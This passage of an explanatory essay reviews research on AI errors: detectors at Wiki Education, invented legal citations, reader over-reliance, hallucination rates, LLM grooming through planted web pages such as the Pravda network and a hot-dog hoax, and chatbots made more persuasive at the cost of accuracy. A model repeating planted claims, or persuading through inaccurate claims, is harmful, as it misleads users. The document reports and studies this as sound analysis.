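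The drop is encouraging, but the 25% is a projection and there was no control group. Wiki Education also has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Students who know about the detector can rewrite their text or run it through software that disguises AI writing, and either would look like success in these figures. Pangram's maker provided the service for free, though Wiki Education itself decided to keep using it.

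Even if the whole drop is real, most of Wikipedia lacks the conditions that produced it. Wiki Education has paid staff, a training course and university teachers who can ask a student to explain a paragraph. An anonymous editor elsewhere on Wikipedia may never read a warning. Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after measurement for English Wikipedia as a whole.

Bans on other volunteer sites offer a rough comparison. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) used a detector to estimate how many answers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, were AI-written. Communities that banned such answers had significantly fewer of them than communities that didn't, but the bans never eliminated them. As at Wiki Education, some of the reduction could be due to people getting better at disguising AI-written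 text.

Enforcement also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, Wikipedia warns editors not to reject text for its style alone, since some people naturally write like an LLM. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a contributor with 16 years of experience on Wikipedia says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text and couldn't get the accusation withdrawn. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but false accusations are likely wherever people judge authorship by style. ClueBot NG's mistakes mostly affected newcomers, while false accusations of AI use could also drive away people who do the checking.

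Wikipedia has few people to spare for checking AI-generated content. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI generated content* says that AI Cleanup has more than 200 registered volunteers. Fast deletion requires an administrator, and Bluerasberry and colleagues report that English Wikipedia's active administrators fell to 411 in April 2026, the lowest number on record.

### AI as a checker

The argument from scale depends on writing getting easier while checking doesn't. Optimists can reply that the same technology makes both easier. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested this reply on American law, where invented citations are a growing burden on judges.

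The three Princeton researchers built LePhantomCite, a test of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Most of the material came from appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI writing was common. The researchers inserted five kinds of errors, then asked LLMs to find them, both from the text alone and as agents that could search legal databases and the web. An agent using GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, performed best.

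| Error | Share that the GPT-5 agent caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| A real case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page reference is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall, the agent caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than the same model without search. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had left in the original briefs, including a case cited to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

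The agent did badly on page references because it often couldn't see the pages. Free databases frequently omit the official page numbers, and many court opinions are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, which charge for access. A more capable model would have the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues therefore want courts to publish every opinion for free in an official format. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, but it doesn't allow AI agents.

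Courts and publishers could remove this obstacle, so it is contingent in Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton's terms. It also affects science and Wikipedia, where an AI checker can't confirm what a paywalled article says unless somebody gives it access.

The 84% for unsupported claims matters most for Wikipedia, because Wiki Education's staff spent a month finding errors of this kind by hand. Zhao and colleagues think the gap between what LLMs can produce and what checkers can detect is probably widening for such errors. The Princeton test gives some reason to doubt this, at least where the checker can read the source. But the researchers planted the errors in that test, and the ones LLMs make in ordinary use may be subtler.

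A checker must also avoid flagging real references. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, of which 27 are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. A program that catches all 27 but wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms. Somebody will have to look into every flag, and about four out of five will be wrong. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' team spent most of its month on real references. The journal can pass this work to authors by asking them for a link to, or a copy of, each flagged reference.

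LLMs' citations have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. The error rate fell substantially after GPT-3.5 but later rose again, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, including obscure ones that take longer to look up. If a model makes half as many errors per citation but cites twice as many cases, a judge's clerk has twice as many citations to check to find the same number of errors.

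The catalogues that checkers depend on are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. A program that accepts any listing as proof will approve a fake once enough authors have copied it, so looking for the paper itself would be safer. Zhao and colleagues' own method has this weakness, since it accepts a title that several papers cite consistently.

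### Comparing the delays

The earlier defences took years to work too, so a rising error rate isn't enough to show that checking has failed for good.

| Problem | Began | What reduced it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bombing | By 2003 | Google's new algorithm, January 2007 | At least 3 years |
| Vandalism on Wikipedia | 2001 | Repair bots, from mid-2006 | About 5 years |
| Spam | 1994, counting from the lawyers' Usenet advertisement | Filters that one analyst thought had made it manageable by 2006 | About 12 years |
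| Invented references from LLMs | Late 2022 | Nothing proven yet | 4 years so far |

By this measure, science isn't late in adapting. The share of damaged page views on Wikipedia also kept growing until the bots arrived, and a researcher writing in early 2006 could reasonably have concluded that the volunteers weren't keeping up. If we count from mid-2024, when invented references began to rise steeply, journals and preprint servers have had only about two and a half years to respond. Wikipedia adopted its first fast-deletion rule for AI text less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

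The comparison is less reassuring about the future. Google could stop most Google bombs with one change, and a bot could patrol all of Wikipedia, but thousands of scientific journals must each decide to screen references and pay for it. In that respect science is closer to Usenet, which had no central operator, although a few services, such as arXiv and the large publishers, could still screen much of the literature. Correcting a published paper also takes far longer than reverting a Wikipedia edit, so fake references from 2025 will probably remain after new ones become rare.

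The usual delay seems the better explanation for invented titles. A program can look up a title for very little money, most reviewers never looked them up, and arXiv now punishes authors who don't check theirs. If publishers adopt screening widely, these errors could become uncommon within a few years. LLMs could also get better at citing real papers, which would reduce invented titles but leave readers with more references that exist but don't support the text.

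There is less reason to be confident about those unsupported claims. To check them, a person or a capable AI system has to get the source and read it carefully. The best-documented success so far involved a few thousand supervised students. Wikipedia avoids much of this work through presumptive removal, which means deleting suspect text without reading it, but a journal can't do that with a paper whose author insists that every reference is sound.

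Researchers could test the more hopeful forecast by repeating Zhao and colleagues' measurement on preprints from after May 2026. If the rate falls on arXiv but stays high on servers without a similar penalty, the ban is probably working. If it falls everywhere, better models or wider screening are more likely causes. A continued rise on arXiv would mean the penalty came too late or deterred too few authors.

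## Whether readers notice fluent errors and learn from them

Most AI errors reach users without going through a reviewer or moderator, because chatbots answer users directly. Whether an error does harm then depends on what the user notices. An invented reference, for example, does little damage if the reader doubts it.

### Cues that good writing hides

Readers have long treated bad writing as a sign of bad information. This works because people who know little about a subject usually write about it badly. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 100 answers on a forum are wrong, and 12 of the wrong answers are clumsily written, as are 8 of the 80 right ones. A reader who skips every clumsy answer is left with 80 answers, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, even if the reader knows nothing about the subject. If a chatbot writes all 100 answers equally well, the reader can't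 use the quality of the writing to filter out wrong ones.

Length can mislead readers in a similar way. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely an LLM's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

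Disagreement among search results is a cue that doesn't depend on style. Someone who sees two health agencies giving different advice knows, before opening either page, that there is something to look into. A single answer can present one conclusion without mentioning the disagreement. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025 and found that the AI answers contained less varied information than the ordinary results in every category of query.

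Links to sources are supposed to make up for this, but Google doesn't always show them. In the same data, AI answers included references 92% of the time for most topics but only 50% for Covid-19. Google's AI answered 1% of the Covid-19 queries in 2024 and 66% a year later.

### Where people look and what they open

Readers can compare Google's AI Overview with the ordinary results by scrolling down. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people do this. The researchers gave 36 people in Melbourne ten search tasks on imitation Google pages, each with an AI Overview above ten links. They removed the source links from the AI text because the links didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment.

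Participants spent 59% of their viewing time on the AI text and 9% on the first ordinary result. Per word, they looked at the AI text about five times as long as at the list. But people were already in the habit of reading one answer at the top of the page before AI Overviews. Allawati and colleagues compare their figures with a 2020 study by Zhijing Wu and colleagues, in which the first result got 31% of viewing time when the page contained only links and 20% when a short direct answer appeared above them. The two studies used different people and pages, so the comparison is rough.

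The preference for the AI text was weaker when a task required people to understand a topic rather than recall a fact. They spent 26 seconds on the AI text and 19 on the links, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On tasks that required analysis, they again spent clearly more time on the AI text.

When asked afterwards which they trusted more, 15 participants chose the ordinary results, 12 chose the AI and six had no clear preference. Eight mentioned a need to check what the AI said. Four complained that it didn't name its sources, but this was because of how the experimenters set it up, so people may trust the real product somewhat more. All 36 participants had university degrees, and the tasks avoided health and politics. The experiment measured where people looked, but it included no planted errors to test whether they would notice mistakes.

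The best field data on whether people open sources come from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, which included 68,879 different searches.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
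| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The gaps between the two kinds of page remained after adjusting for query wording and each person's habits. However, the researchers did not see the pages as users had seen them. They repeated the searches in April, and Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) acknowledges that a summary may change over time. PPC Land reports that Google called the methodology flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

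A later field experiment answers part of that objection. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer and randomly hid AI Overviews from some of them. According to PPC Land, seeing an AI Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without any click by 34.5%, but did not improve people's experience of searching. The summaries therefore cause at least part of the drop in clicks, which can't be explained only by their appearing on questions that need no further reading.

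Readers often have good reason not to click. Someone who wanted to know when a film came out can stop at the right year. But Pew's 1% is low even compared with how often the summaries are wrong. At Oumi's error rate of 9%, 1,000 summaries would include 90 wrong ones, but readers would make only 10 visits to cited sources. Even if all 10 visits were to check wrong summaries, 80 errors would go unchecked at the source. Oumi used hard questions, so the real error rate may be much lower, but even at 2%, the 10 visits could cover at most half of the errors.

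People seem to check chatbots somewhat more. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, opening about 12% of them and hovering over about 22%. They were highly satisfied with nearly all the chatbots, including one whose references were less accurate. People in a study know that someone is watching, so they may check references more than they would at home.

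Links can also affect people who never open them. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education. A link may therefore raise trust in a false answer far more often than it leads someone to discover the error.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

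In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in three experiments with 1,372 participants to test whether people would catch them. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with equal confidence.

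| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People given more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

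The same figures suggest that having the chatbot can improve people's overall results, which the term "surrender" obscures. If the chatbot is right half the time, people who have it solve about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it. By this calculation, the chatbot helped overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. People's mistake was to follow it when it was wrong, and if a tool is usually right, that mistake can have a small effect on the total number of correct answers. It can still matter a lot to someone who gets a wrong answer to an important question.

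Another sensible response to a hard question is to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

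In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next experiment had 812 participants. Those with AI got 10% of the answers right and those without it got 28%, yet average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. Showing the advice automatically, as Google does, had the same effect as letting people ask for it.

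Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the AI would get wrong, and newer models answered many of them correctly. Their experiments therefore measure how people react to a bad answer, not how often they will get one. The results do suggest that failure can be harder to notice with a chatbot than it tends to be with search, because people get a fluent wrong answer instead of ten links with nothing useful in them, and they think they have found what they needed.

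### Money, feedback and expressed doubt

People might not have cared enough about uniforms and baseball bats, so in three of their experiments Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second of the three, they also reminded people of the stakes before every question. The share of questions people declined to answer rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it.

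The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. When money was at stake, people were a little more cautious whether or not they had AI, and those with AI consulted it less often and got more answers right. They still answered far too often. In the experiment with reminders, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, when they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

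Feedback seems to help more. Shaw and Nave's third experiment had 450 participants. Half of them got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, and their trust was better calibrated rather than just lower.

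The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't separate their effects, though Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that payment alone does less. Even with both, people solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. On a puzzle that they had to do without it, people with the same incentives got 64%. (Time pressure, which Shaw and Nave tested on 485 others, made everyone less accurate but didn't reliably change how well they distinguished good advice from bad.)

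Everyday chatbot use rarely provides such feedback. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10 of 100 answers and the user notices 2 of the errors. To the user, it seems right 98% of the time. More use won't correct that impression, because the user counts the eight unnoticed errors as correct answers. If the user then grows less careful and notices only one error in the next hundred answers, the chatbot will seem to have improved. This is probably the main reason to doubt that experience alone will teach people how much to trust a chatbot.

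Programming ought to be an exception, since programmers find out when their code doesn't work. Yet *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes some who relied on AI even more when they got stuck. One had used it for unfamiliar parts of a project, and it changed so much at once that the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. Some students were ashamed of depending on AI. These accounts come from interviews and focus groups, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but they do illustrate that noticing a failure isn't enough if the person doesn't know how to fix it.

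An AI system could instead show users how uncertain its answers are. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded an LLM's explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Aral and colleagues report that highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI search answer reduced overreliance without slowing people down.

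Such signals work because they differ from one answer to the next. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears under both right and wrong answers, so it can lower trust in general without showing anyone which answer to check. The banners that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested on search results had this weakness, since they made people doubt accurate results. Expressed doubt doesn't help when a model's wrong answer is worded confidently. A company whose model expresses doubt also has to accept a product that sounds less impressive.

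### Lawyers under penalty

Court filings are a harder test of learning. Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, they can look up a case in minutes, and their opponents gain by exposing a fake one. Lawyers have also had plenty of warning since *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which two lawyers trusted ChatGPT.

At the time, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread and "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) quoted that forecast and called it naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had collected 116 decisions from 12 countries about AI-invented material in court, including 20 from that month.

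Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The number of cases in it has kept growing.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| About 23 January 2026 | 912 | 3.3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.8 |
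| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

(The June total comes from the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the daily averages are the number of cases added divided by the number of days.) The number of cases added per day barely changed during 2026, which may mean the problem has stopped accelerating. But Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them, so the date a case enters the database is only a rough guide to when the error happened.

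Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, sorted the US entries by decision date. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in 2026 by 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465.

Most of the people caught in the United States are not lawyers. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The split was almost the same a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn counted 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* People who can't afford a lawyer have the most to gain from a free chatbot and are the least able to judge its answers. They also tend to be new to the courts, so what one of them learns does little to help the next.

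Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This may partly reflect how many American lawyers work in such firms, but lawyers in small firms also have fewer colleagues to check a draft. Two years after *Mata*, many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools could invent cases. Others had paid for products designed for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such products still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

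### What the courts did

Penalties are common but often light. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and 158 list a monetary amount, with a median of $3,000. The largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an expert called this sum the highest of its kind in Canada.

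A New York judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. If courts do this regularly, lawyers will have a reason to check their opponents' citations even when their clients wouldn't otherwise pay for the work.

Judges are also more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. In two of the appeals court decisions that Vaquill quotes, the judges wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had admitted their errors sooner. In the Delaware case in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge fined two lawyers $3,000 but not a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. This leniency gets fake citations out of a case sooner, which limits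 the harm each one does, but it doesn't prevent them.

New rules have been slower and less uniform. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so such a rule is mostly a timely reminder. Pfefferkorn thinks the message may not get through until every court demands a declaration and every state bar requires training. Pfefferkorn also expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file invented cases anyway.

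### Counts without a denominator

An optimist can object that none of these counts shows a failure to learn. The number of cases depends on three things:

**Cases recorded = filings that use AI × share with invented material × share that a court catches and Charlotin finds**

Only the second of these depends on how careful lawyers are, and the other two have almost certainly grown. More lawyers use AI than in 2024, judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. In one January 2026 entry, the program found at least two invented or misquoted authorities in a brief that the court had not fully checked.

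Between 2024 and 2026, the yearly number of American cases involving lawyers grew about 33-fold, if we use the estimate of 465 for 2026. If AI-assisted filings became five times as common and the share of fakes caught and recorded became seven times as large, the count would grow 35-fold even if lawyers were just as careless as before. If either increase was larger than that, the average lawyer using AI has become more careful. Nobody has measured either increase, so the objection is sound. Vaquill makes the same point about the database, which omits every AI-assisted filing that nobody challenged.

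Willison's forecast still fails despite this objection. He expected publicity to protect lawyers, but hundreds a year are still caught making a mistake that has been in the news since 2023. Opponents and judges also have to deal with each fake citation, whatever the rate. The counts don't show whether a larger group of lawyers read the same stories and now checks every case.

Repeat offences provide some evidence of whether lawyers learn from AI errors, even if the number of lawyers who use AI is unknown, because anyone whom a court has already caught has had a strong warning. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Most of the others had not reappeared, which may mean that lawyers learn from their own penalties. But many of the cases were only a few months old, and lawyers may have written some of the repeat filings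 before the first order came.

Courts could settle the question by taking a random sample of filings from each year and checking all their citations, whether or not anyone had complained. Liu and colleagues showed that software can now do most of this work. If the share of filings with invented cases fell while AI use rose, either lawyers would be learning or their tools would be improving.

### A moving target

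Those two explanations are hard to separate because users are learning about tools that keep changing. Current models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures below come from two of its reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

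| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Each rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't know, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions (another invented number). At a rate of 59%, the first would give 118 wrong answers among the 918 questions it attempts, or 13%. At 4%, the second would give 8 wrong answers among 808, or 1%. Anyone who had learned from the second model that its answers are nearly always right would be badly misled by the first. The models in the table also know different amounts, so a model that guesses often may still be right more often overall.

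Someone who learned to read Google's results in 2005 could use much of that skill for years. But a user who learns a chatbot's weak points may find that the next version has different ones, and the company may switch versions without the user noticing. Researchers have the same problem, because a model has often been replaced by the time an experiment with it appears in a journal. Lessons about a particular model therefore go out of date quickly, though a habit such as opening the source should remain useful.

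As a tool's error rate falls, people check it less, which is the problem Bender described. The harm this does depends on how much they checked before. The table shows five invented cases, each with 1,000 answers.

| Case | Errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, old tool | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Ordinary user, much better tool | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Ordinary user, slightly better tool | 80 | 10% | 72 |
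| Careful professional, old tool | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Same professional, much better tool and little checking | 20 | 10% | 18 |

The ordinary user who checks less after the tool improves a lot still misses far fewer errors than before. If the tool improves only a little, the user who checks less misses more errors than before. The professional who checks less misses more errors even with the much better tool, because their earlier checking caught nearly everything.

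A person who catches half of the errors can at most double the share they miss by giving up checking, so halving the number of errors is enough to compensate. A person who catches 95% would miss 20 times as many, so the tool would have to make a twentieth as many errors. Readers of AI Overviews open few sources, so they have little of that kind of checking to give up, and more accurate summaries should help them almost in proportion to the drop in errors. A lawyer who has always looked up every case should keep doing so until invented cases are extremely rare. For both, heavier use or errors that are harder to spot would reduce the benefit.

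### School rules

Schools are still deciding what students may rely on AI for. In September 2026, New York City, the largest American school district, announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*).

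These rules go further than Middlebury College's 2007 rule against citing Wikipedia, though they may soften into advice, as that rule did. They will be harder to enforce outside the classroom because AI-written homework has no citation to reveal it.

The districts had little research to guide them. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban prevents students from having AI do their work at school, but it also makes it harder for teachers to teach them to check AI answers. The lessons on lateral reading are one of the few methods known to have improved students' judgment of online sources.

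## What changes when AI systems can be steered, persuade and act

A student who copies a chatbot's mistake has the mistaken text in front of them, and the mistake is usually accidental. Other AI mistakes can be caused deliberately or happen where the user doesn't see them. Outsiders can steer a chatbot by planting web pages for it to find. A chatbot can also argue, answering each doubt as the user raises it. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can do harm without anybody believing anything false. Discussions of AI manipulation often treat steering, persuasion and action as one problem, although they weaken different defences.

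### Planted pages

Web pages influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. Companies train models on huge collections of web text, and many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question and summarise what they find. A page planted for chatbots to find in a search can change answers within a day, and its influence ends when the company stops retrieving it. A claim that a model picked up in training may outlast the page, and the company may not know which pages it came from. Planting pages to influence answers in either way is called LLM grooming.

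Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship used the faster route. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 radio broadcast, he says that both ChatGPT and Google repeated his claim. At first some answers suggested that the page might be a joke, so he added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to work. The false answer lasted for weeks. By the time of the broadcast, Google's AI was describing the championship as a hoax and citing Germain. He had helped correct the answer by publishing an article about the trick, which a real manipulator wouldn't do.

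Germain also found companies using the method. A supplement maker had gotten AI answers to dismiss serious health concerns about its products, and a hair transplant clinic in Turkey had apparently gotten itself recommended as the best. After his investigation, Google stated explicitly that this kind of manipulation breaks its rules, but he found another example the same day.

So far this repeats the history of search spam. A reporter again found what the automatic defences missed, and Google can still demote a page for everyone at once. But J.C. Penney needed thousands of paid links to climb Google's results, while Germain needed one post on a personal website. His target was easier because no other page discussed his championship. The clinic had plenty of rivals, though, so the method isn't limited to topics nobody else has covered.

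An ordinary results page would also have shown searchers that the claim naming Tom Germain as champion came from tomgermain.com, a strong hint that he had published it himself. An AI answer shows the source only as a small link that few people open.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected grooming is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In a NewsGuard audit published in March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the disinformation in another 48.2%, sometimes while citing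 the network's pages, and the remaining answers were inconclusive.

The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that, a month before the audit, the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. If so, the argument that limited demand keeps misinformation harmless only partly applies to the network, because a propaganda site that hardly anyone visits can still reach people who ask a chatbot an innocent question.

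*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much less to worry about. On one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one also warned that the claims were unverified or disputed.

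The 34 citations were concentrated in certain kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers conclude that data voids, where reliable pages are scarce, explain the citations better than grooming does. They expected successful grooming to produce citations across all kinds of question. That test doesn't separate the two explanations well, because a sensible propagandist would concentrate on topics that reliable outlets ignore, which would produce the same result. The explanations are also compatible, since data voids are the condition in which a propagandist's attempts at grooming work. Lawfare describes propagandists repeating distinctive terms across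 fringe websites until AI systems pick them up, and Ridl also considers the two sets of findings compatible. The researchers acknowledge that somebody may create a void on purpose.

The gap between 33% and 5% is harder to explain. The two teams tested different chatbots about six weeks apart, and only five of the study's 13 questions came from NewsGuard. According to the study, NewsGuard counted claims that chatbots had flagged as false, but The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked claims separately. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell which is right. Neither team used a sample of questions that people really ask. The study argues that ordinary users will rarely see such answers, because they appear only when someone asks a very specific question on a neglected topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

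The study recommends that search companies pass warnings about data voids to chatbots and work with news organisations to fill the voids in advance. Both are institutional adaptations, and the second requires funding.

People can also encounter planted claims in sources they trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites, which could bring material from sanctioned Russian outlets into Wikipedia under another name.

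### Persuasion in conversation

In 2023 *Misinformation reloaded?* mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. Experiments have since tested part of it by measuring how far one conversation can move somebody's opinion.

The largest study is Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with control groups and checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims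 the chatbots made.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed message | 41% to 52% more |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% more |
| Instructions to use many facts and pieces of evidence | 27% more than a basic instruction to persuade |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | Less than 1 point on the scale |

Optimists and critics disagree about whether conversation adds anything to the same kind of message on a page. The first row shows that it does, so defences built for fixed text may not be enough. The last row supports the optimists, who doubted that personal tailoring would matter much.

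Making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A chatbot that they had optimised for persuasion in every way they could moved opinions by about 16 points, but roughly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly by making many claims, and the more claims a model made, the more of them tended to be wrong. The false claims themselves may not have persuaded people.

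The problem that text is faster to produce than to check now also arises within a single conversation. If a chatbot makes 20 claims in nine minutes and each takes two minutes to look up, the user needs 40 minutes to check them. People who judge an argument by how much evidence it offers, which is normally reasonable, are at a disadvantage against a system that can produce unlimited evidence.

However, the participants were paid to have a political conversation with a chatbot. Most people don't seek one out, and a campaign can't make them stay for nine minutes. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, the average shift across all voters is a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to attention as a limit on what such systems can do outside the laboratory.

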